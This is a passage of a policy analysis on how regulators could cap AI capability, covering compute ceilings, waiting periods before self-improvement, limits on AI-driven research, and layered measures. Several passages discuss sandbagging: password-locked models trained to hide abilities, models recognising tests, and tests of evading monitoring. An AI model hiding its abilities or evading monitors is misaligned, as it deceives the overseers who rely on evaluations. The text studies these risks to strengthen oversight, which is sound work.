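The call listed three problems. Benchmarks for dangerous abilities were too easy and could not give strong evidence that a danger was real. The science behind them was underdeveloped, so evaluators could test current models but struggled to predict what future ones would be able to do. Independent evaluators also had too little access, and tighter security at the companies would make access harder to get.

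Its open questions bear directly on a cap. They include how abilities grow with model size and computing power (the forecasting problem), what improvements after release should trigger a new test, and how to set a measurable threshold for world-class human performance. But for new benchmarks it preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to tests of more general skills, so work on a measure of general capability fitted better under its heading for the science of evaluation.

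Grants were typically to range from $200,000 to $5 million and last six months to two years. That is enough money for useful measurements. Timing people on 30 month-long tasks, for example, would take 15,000 hours and cost $1.5 million at an assumed $100 an hour. Time is a bigger problem. If the trend in METR's November figures continued, the longest horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 86 hours after six months and about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of human work, after two years. A team that spent a two-year grant building month-long tasks would finish with tasks too short to measure the best models.

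### What supporters of a ban contribute

Under ControlAI's published plans, a future regulator and its expert board would do the measuring, and Miotti wants governments and economists to build the benchmarks. The plans describe no measurement research that ControlAI would carry out or fund. That is reasonable for a campaign group, but it means the proposed cap depends on institutions that mostly work on other questions.

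The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also wants a halt, has done more on the technical side. Barnett, who worked on its study of the requirements for a halt, also co-wrote the analysis arguing that tests can't give an upper bound on ability. MIRI's draft treaty, outlined in its *Summary* (2026), would begin as an agreement between the United States and China. A technical body would update the treaty's thresholds and "might also take steps" to evaluate new models. Evaluation can be optional because the treaty relies mainly on other restrictions, including limits on research. *Article IX* of a similar draft from If Anyone Builds It would let an international agency embed auditors in selected high-risk organisations and interview researchers who once worked on banned topics. Gyges's objection that the company can send auditors home wouldn't apply, because these auditors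 would answer to the agency.

The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on extinction risk from AI, has contributed a measure that defines AGI by ten domains of human ability. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, led the work.

### The least-served demands

Outsiders help least with warning, before training ends, that a model may exceed the cap. The companies hold the figures that would support such a forecast. Governments outside the EU have no right to demand these figures, and the American framework starts near release. Embedded evaluators may be able to see them, but none has yet published a procedure for using them to approve or refuse a training run.

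Research on resistance to gaming also has a gap, because Apollo and AISI study whether a model might hide its abilities on its own initiative, whereas under a cap the developer might want to hide them. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed that this is feasible by training models to conceal a chosen ability unless the prompt contained a password. The models looked less capable to any tester without the password.

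In its call, Open Philanthropy asked how easily someone could hide a model's capabilities in a way that is hard to detect, and whether testers could reliably tell. Inspecting training records is probably the most promising way to detect this, since a developer has to train the model to hide its capabilities at some point. That again requires access that companies now grant only voluntarily.

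## Limits that do not rest on one capability score

Some supporters of slowing AI would avoid scoring general capability and instead regulate things that officials can count or time, such as the computing power used to train a model or the number of days before a developer may use it for research. Officials can check most of these without testing the model. But to justify a particular limit, they would often need to know how capable the resulting models will be.

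### Ceilings on computing power

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by MIRI, is one of the strictest proposals. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

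The proposal limits computing power because inspectors can verify it. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them, so the coalition could trace existing chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep chips outside monitored facilities if their combined computing power exceeded that of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running continuously would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, two years to reach 10²⁴ and 200 years to reach 10²⁶. A secret developer with the largest permitted unmonitored cluster therefore could not repeat a 10²⁶ run.

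Anthony Aguirre's ceilings are much higher. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he proposes limits of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation that goes into any model's output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the speed at which a model runs. Both are starting values that governments could adjust. Aguirre thinks AI chips are easier to control than enriched uranium, which is also scarce and hard to produce, because manufacturers can build controls into the chips. For example, a chip could connect only to approved chips, or stop working when a regulator withholds the next instalment of its licence.

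The limit on running speed covers gains from computing power used after training, which a training ceiling misses. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving when users give them far more computing power per task than they used in training. But Aguirre's speed limit is generous, since a system running at it would perform 3.6 × 10²³ operations in an hour, over a third of what MIRI would allow for an entire training run.

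### The models that needed less than 10²⁶

Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which appears to put them below the threshold for "frontier" models in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). McCandlish's figure includes them too, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread about the disclosure. The models below the threshold therefore do fall outside the legal definition.

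Anthropic may still be covered. Under the definitions in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a company that has trained, or started to train, one model above the line is a frontier developer. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" means the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. He guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.

According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better training methods. He thinks a developer could stay among the leaders without exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run, even with no limit on its internal research. It would still need enormous computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but a ceiling on single runs doesn't count the experiments. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the legal threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵.

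In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules aimed at the scale of pretraining would become less effective as developers found other ways to improve their models.

| Training FLOP | Where the line appears | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI | Ban |
| 10²⁵ | ControlAI | Training licence |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Stricter duties |
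| 10²⁶ | California and New York | Safety and transparency duties |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre | Ban |

If Nesov's estimates are right, Aguirre's ceiling would probably have allowed every Claude model so far. The first to exceed it might be the larger model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, which Nesov estimates will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. MIRI's ceiling would have stopped DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can already download both models. The two ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, although both are meant to prevent superintelligence. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because, they acknowledge, nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities.

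### Why a compute line needs capability tests

A regulator choosing a compute ceiling wants to know the smallest training run that could produce a dangerous model, and can find out only by training models of different sizes and testing what they can do. That size shrinks as methods improve. Patel and Han's comparison of 2019 and 2025 methods found a 44-fold gain in efficiency, or about 1.9-fold a year. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's new methods of 2026 alone gave about a threefold gain. The next table shows how far MIRI's ceiling would have to fall to keep the capability of the best permitted model constant.

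| Years after the ban | Ceiling if methods improve 1.9-fold a year | Ceiling if they improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 4.3 × 10²² | 4.1 × 10²¹ |
| 10 | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ |

After ten years, 16 unmonitored chips could complete the largest permitted run in about 31 hours at the slower rate and 18 minutes at the faster one. Inspectors could not catch such a run by counting chips. MIRI's plan therefore also restricts research that would improve AI or make the agreement harder to verify, and relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. If those restrictions worked, methods would improve much more slowly than in the table. Without them, a compute ceiling would protect people for a few years, and a regulator would have to keep measuring progress to lower it in time.

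Algorithmic progress is hard to measure because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A regulator who estimated progress from small experiments would underestimate it and lower the ceiling too slowly. Davidson wants AI companies to publish data on how their efficiency gains vary with scale.

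A compute ceiling still has the advantage that the regulator would need to test only the best model trained just below it, perhaps once or twice a year, instead of scoring every model to decide whether it is legal. Developers would know before each run whether it was allowed. If the tests were poor, the regulator could set the ceiling lower to compensate, though that would ban more systems that are useful.

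The forum thread also raised a problem for international agreements. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would make improvements in training methods public, reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. backslashN worried that if leading models need less compute than people thought, unmonitored clusters could soon be large enough to use those methods. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier and the pause would have to be shorter. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, which is again a question about capability.

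### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help build better models. A developer would have to wait after finishing a new frontier model before using it to develop the next. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait voluntarily and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

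Suppose developing the next model would take 120 days with the old model's help, and the new model makes the work s times as fast once researchers may use it. If they must wait w days before using it, development takes w + (120 − w) / s days.

| Wait | Days to the next model if s = 2 | Days if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 12 |
| 14 days | 67 | 25 |
| 60 days | 90 | 66 |
| 90 days | 105 | 93 |

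A waiting period is one of the few limits that become more effective as AI improves, because the wait matters most when the new model is most useful. With a tenfold speed-up, a 90-day wait makes development take almost eight times as long, and no speed-up could bring the total below 90 days. The regulator does not have to know s for this to work.

It still requires some measurement, because the law would have to say which changes make a model new. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining existing models, which produces a series of versions with no obvious boundary between them. If minor updates were exempt, a developer could split one large improvement into ten small ones and never wait. To prevent this, a regulator would have to compare each version with the last one that completed a wait. That is easier than placing a model on an absolute scale, because both versions come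 from one company and can answer the same questions.

The date the wait starts matters too. In August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model with a pretraining loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, which it released later. If the wait started only at a model's release, researchers could use a model of that strength before the wait began. Evaluators inside the company would have to confirm when training ended and check that nobody used the model for research during the wait.

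A waiting period doesn't limit how capable AI eventually becomes, and a 90-day wait still allows up to four model generations a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing the risks enough would take many years of slower development. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

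### Limits on research done by AI

A regulator could also limit how much AI research AI itself does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

AI's share of the work is easy to misjudge because it depends on what is counted. If AI writes 95% of a project's code and people choose every experiment, its share could be 95% by lines of code or zero by decisions. People could also easily get around a limit on AI-written lines of code by retyping what the model wrote. The speed-up in research is closer to what worries people, but measuring it requires estimating how fast the research would have gone without AI.

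In one simple model, progress depends on researchers' productivity and the computing power available for experiments. If productivity rises by a factor q while computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of qᵃ, where a is between 0 and 1 and measures how much progress depends on productivity. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.

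| Value of a | Speed-up in progress when productivity rises fourfold |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times |

Anthropic judged that the overall pace had less than doubled, which in this model means that a is below 0.5. A regulator who thought a was 0.7 would have put the same AI model over a twofold limit.

A company could reduce the uncertainty with an experiment that randomly assigns some research projects to teams with the new model and others to teams without it, then compares how long they took. This would measure productivity on ordinary projects but miss breakthroughs that happen once a year, and a strong company would lose time on the projects without the model. Another option is to check whether a capability index has started to rise faster, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. That depends on the capability score that the rule was supposed to avoid,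 and it can't separate the model's contribution from a human researcher's good idea.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the computing power that companies devote to improving capabilities. Each company would log its workloads, including the GPU-hours, user, model and kind of work, and an independent auditor would verify a public summary. In their example, capabilities work takes up 66% of a company's computing power without a limit and 20% with one, and more computing power goes to serving customers. They acknowledge that a company determined to cheat could get around basic logging, but think additional checks could limit the error to about 6%.

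Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself very rapidly, by about a year. They think this is probably too short and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. A fixed percentage also becomes less strict as companies buy more chips. Cutting research from 66% to 15% of a company's computing power reduces it by a factor of 4.4, so the company would have as much for research as before once its total computing power had doubled a little more than twice.

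The auditor would need no capability score, but would have to decide which research improves capabilities. A study of why a model makes mistakes might be safety research, but it might also help train a better model. Dean and Larsen propose rules for making that distinction. Under a strict limit, companies would have a strong incentive to describe their experiments as safety work, so an auditor would need specialists to examine the code as well as the company's description of it.

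### Rules that depend on the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies instead of individual models. Their rules would apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research, regardless of how much computing power any one model used. The rules would cover such a company even if all its models were trained below 10²⁶ FLOP, and would extend to its internal models and experiments.

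California already combines the two approaches. Its strictest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. A rich start-up with no product could train a very large model and stay below that threshold. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would avoid this by covering developers that spent at least $100 million over the previous year, provided that a single model accounted for at least $5 million, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The foundation worries that differing state definitions would force developers to comply with many sets of rules.

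A company's research spending is much easier to audit than the capability of its models, although the company could move research to a subsidiary or a foreign partner. But a spending threshold only determines which companies must follow the rules. A company with a $10 billion research budget might produce a weak model, and a small company might have a strong one because it stole a leading model's weights. If the rule for large companies is to build nothing above the capability cap, the regulator still needs to measure whether their models exceed it.

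### The case against limiting models

Zach Stein-Perlman objects that under a cap on loss, training methods would keep improving while companies waited at the limit. This objection applies to any limit on models. In the thread under Davidmanheim's post, Stein-Perlman calls restricting the creation of overly capable models a fundamentally bad way to slow progress. His first choice is limits on research computing like those Dean and Larsen propose, and his second is a waiting period before deployment.

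If training methods became three times as efficient each year during a two-year halt on stronger models, a developer could start the next run with the equivalent of nine times the old computing power. Efficiency gains would also weaken a ceiling on training compute, since the largest permitted run would become more powerful every year. MIRI's plan addresses this by also restricting research.

However, limiting research controls how fast AI advances but does not set a point at which it must stop. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs "above a specified capability level" appear. Officials could slow progress without measuring that level, but they would not know whether they had slowed it enough or when AI had reached the level. Stein-Perlman's argument is therefore a good reason to add research limits to a capability cap,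 but a cap is still needed if some level of AI must never be built.

### Combining measures whose errors overlap

Kaplan would address the weaknesses of pretraining loss by combining it with other measures. The regime that 机器之心 describes would keep loss as an early warning and also track a broad index of capability after post-training, internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, along with how far people remain involved. Embedded evaluators would test internal models, and a waiting period would give them time to do it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) would similarly include loss as one component of a wider set of limits.

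Several weak measures can make a strong one if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of four measures misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the misses are unrelated, all four will miss the same model 0.2⁴ of the time, or about once in 600. If half of each measure's misses instead have a cause shared by all four, that cause alone will make them all miss one dangerous model in ten. The regulator could stop a model after one alarm or require two. The last row assumes that each measure gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless models, independently of the others.

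| | One alarm is enough | Two alarms needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model passes, unrelated misses | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Dangerous model passes, shared cause in one in ten | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| Harmless model stopped | 18.5% | 1.4% |

When their misses share a cause, the four measures together miss about 10% of dangerous models, half as many as a single measure would. Requiring a second alarm hardly changes that figure and prevents most of the false stops. A regulator who assumed that the misses were unrelated would think that requiring a second alarm made the rule miss more than ten times as many dangerous models, and might therefore reject the requirement.

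Several of Kaplan's measures are likely to fail together. The index and the monitoring tests both depend on how the finished model behaves, so both results could be too low if the model recognises tests or testers give it too little time. Pretraining loss and the estimate of AI's effect on research both come from company records, which a dishonest company could falsify. Loss and the index complement each other better, since reinforcement learning can raise the index without changing the loss. But a developer could defeat both by keeping the loss artificially high and training the model to underperform.

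A fifth measure would help most if its errors had a different cause from those of the other four. If it caught only half of dangerous models but was unaffected by whatever makes the others fail, it would cut the 10% to about 5%. A much better test with the same weakness as the others would leave it at about 10%. Training compute could be that fifth measure, even though Kaplan considers it a far worse guide to ability than loss. Inspectors can count chips and check electricity use without trusting the model's answers or the company's account of its own research. A developer with unusually efficient methods would be able to stay under a compute ceiling, but its model would also have to go undetected by the index.
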